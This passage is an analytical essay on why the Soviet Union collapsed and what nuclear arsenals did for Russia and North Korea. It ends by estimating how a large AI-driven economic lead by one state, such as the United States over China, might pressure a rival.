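Germany had invaded Russia twice in 30 years, and after 1945 Eastern Europe served as a buffer against a third invasion. Daniel Deudney and G. John Ikenberry argue in *Pushing and pulling* that nuclear weapons freed the Soviet Union from the fear of invasion and made its own expansion too dangerous, and that fewer of the states around it were now aggressive. On this view, Gorbachev could give up the buffer because he no longer needed it. Replying to Deudney and Ikenberry, and to Wohlforth, Campbell Craig argues in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse* (2012) that nobody can answer the larger questions about the collapse without making the nuclear revolution central.

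Understood this way, the collapse fits the nuclear revolution thesis, which implies that buffer states matter less to a country that nobody can safely attack. The thesis also helps explain why the Soviet Union gave up its empire without a major war.

But the arsenal cannot explain the timing. Moscow could also retaliate in 1968, and it still sent tanks into Czechoslovakia. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that nothing important about nuclear weapons changed in the 1980s. In their view, the weapons provided a margin of safety that made retreat easier for many officials to accept, but those officials chose to retreat because of the rising cost of maintaining the Soviet position.

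Soviet leaders may also have thought the margin was thinner than it looked from outside, since Green and Long found that the leaders doubted their ability to retaliate. Podvig's account suggests that countermeasures approved in 1987 made them more confident that their missiles could get through an American defence, which helped them accept deep cuts in their forces.

The thesis has a harder time explaining why the Soviet Union competed so hard. If its missiles kept it safe, it could have cut its army in 1970 and spent the money on its economy. Nobody invaded when Gorbachev finally made large cuts, so the thesis would have been good advice. Snyder (1988) attributes the failure to follow it to domestic politics. Gorbachev's predecessors needed a strategy that satisfied the arms industry, party militants and the intelligentsia at once, and it became overcommitted and expensive. Jervis explains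 the American side of the arms race in a similar way.

Although the Soviet Union largely did not need to compete with the West to protect itself from attack, it did need conventional forces, and an economy that could pay for them, to hold on to its allies. Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe kept unpopular governments in power, which missiles could not do, and those governments fell within months once it was clear that the divisions would stay in their barracks.

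### What Moscow lost and what it kept

Moscow lost its alliance, about a quarter of its territory and half its population. East Germany became part of a united Germany inside NATO. Deudney and Ikenberry (2011) report that scholars disagree about whether the treaties of these years were a negotiated settlement or simply ratified a shift in power. Brooks and Wohlforth's account supports the second view. Gorbachev had hoped that both alliances would dissolve and leave two superpowers, but despite his nuclear arsenal he ended up accepting Western terms, with NATO intact.

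Budjeryn's *Structure Amid Change* describes how the Soviet arsenal still ended up entirely in Russian hands and did not spread among the new states. Russia also took over the Soviet seat on the United Nations Security Council.

Apart from its arsenal, Russia was extremely weak. Output fell by about 40 per cent during the 1990s, and in 1996 the army lost a war against separatists in Chechnya, a region of about a million people. In 1999 NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic despite Russian objections, and bombed Yugoslavia, which Russia supported. But no foreign army attacked Russia. Craig and Amadae attribute this to its arsenal. They may be right, but there is little sign that any Western government wanted to invade, so the arsenal was not seriously tested. American leaders did continue to treat Russia as important. Deudney and Ikenberry note in *The Unravelling of the Cold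 War Settlement* that repairing relations with it was a major aim of President Obama's foreign policy in 2009.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is better evidence of what an arsenal can do for a weaker power. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leverage over Russia is limited, even though the American economy is about 15 times as large and American conventional forces are far superior. President Biden refused to send troops to fight in Ukraine, saying that direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be World War III.

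Russia's nuclear arsenal did not give it a quick victory in Ukraine or stop other countries from making the war more damaging to it. Russian forces failed to take Kyiv. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and sent Ukraine progressively longer-range weapons, while Finland and Sweden joined NATO. In August 2024 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, seized part of Russia's Kursk region and held some of it for months, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. A nuclear arsenal therefore does not always prevent even an invasion when the invader takes only a few border towns.

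### North Korea and economic pressure

North Korea has withstood opponents with a far larger economic advantage than America had over the Soviet Union. South Korea's economy is roughly 60 times the size of the North's, and the American economy is perhaps a thousand times its size, though all estimates for the North are rough. Since North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the UN Security Council has banned most of the country's main exports and capped its oil imports, but the North has kept building nuclear weapons.

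Cuba has withstood an American embargo since the 1960s without nuclear weapons, so North Korea's survival under sanctions does not show that such weapons defeat economic coercion. Governments seldom trade away what they think keeps them in power, whether or not they have the bomb. Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq survived 12 years of severe sanctions, but the United States invaded and overthrew it in 2003. If nuclear weapons have helped North Korea, they have probably done so by protecting it from a similar invasion.

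Even that is uncertain, because North Korea could deter an attack before it had tested a bomb. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's main reactor site but held back, partly because a war could have devastated Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. North Korea has also had help from Russia, in addition to its supplies from China. Russia voted for the sanctions but has since bought North Korean shells for use in Ukraine, and in 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

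North Korea's weapons have also brought it little beyond survival. American troops are still in South Korea more than 70 years after the Korean War, and the North remains one of the poorest countries in Asia. Its opponents have not been able to use their economic superiority to dictate to it, but they have outcompeted it in almost every other way.

### How a tenfold lead would differ

The Soviet Union lost to a rival with an economy two or three times the size of its own. If models of AI-driven growth are right, a leader in AI could have an economy ten or even a hundred times the size of its rival's. If the leader spent 5 per cent of its output on its armed forces, the follower would have to spend half of its own output to match it in the first case, and five times its entire output in the second.

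| Size of leader's economy compared with follower's | Share of output the follower must spend |
|---|---|
| 1.8 times (CIA estimate for 1970) | 9% |
| 2.9 times (Maddison's estimate for 1990) | 15% |
| 10 times | 50% |
| 20 times | 100% |

The Soviet Union spent close to 15 per cent of its output on defence and could not sustain that for long. No state could spend half its output on defence for decades, so a follower facing a tenfold lead would have to abandon distant allies and disputed territory much sooner than Moscow did.

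But the poorer state would not necessarily have to abandon its deterrent. Keeping enough missiles to retaliate becomes more expensive only if the rival uses its wealth to find and intercept them. Russia has kept its deterrent with an economy one-fifteenth the size of America's, though that figure overstates its disadvantage because wages and materials are cheaper in Russia. Adjusted for prices, its economy is about a quarter the size of America's, which is a better guide to how many missiles it can build. Russia also inherited its arsenal, and a state that had to build one while ten times poorer than its rival would have more difficulty.

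The speed at which a gap opens could matter as much as its size. If the leader grows one percentage point a year faster than its rival, a threefold lead takes about 120 years to become tenfold. The Soviet government was slow to respond even to a decline that gradual. Growth broke down in the mid-1970s, and the leadership was discussing the problem by 1980, but policy did not change radically until 1988. In RAND's simulations of an intelligence explosion, a hundredfold gap typically opened in about ten years. A government that took as long as Moscow did would not change course until after the contest had been decided.

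China, the most likely follower, also differs from the Soviet Union in ways that should make it more resilient. Its economy is about two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, and larger than America's after adjusting for prices. It trades with almost every country and makes much of the world's electronics, whereas the West shut the Soviet Union out of global production. More than 90 per cent of its people are Han Chinese, and it has no allied governments that depend on its troops. A large American lead in AI could still reduce China's influence in Asia, but the Soviet case gives little reason to expect the country to break up.

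The peaceful ending may be the hardest part to repeat. It depended on Gorbachev's unwillingness to use force and on a belief that the country would be safe after it retreated. During the coup of August 1991, hardliners detained Gorbachev and took the briefcase for authorising a nuclear launch, but they gave up after three days. No foreign power was threatening the Soviet arsenal, so the hardliners had no reason to fear losing it if they waited.
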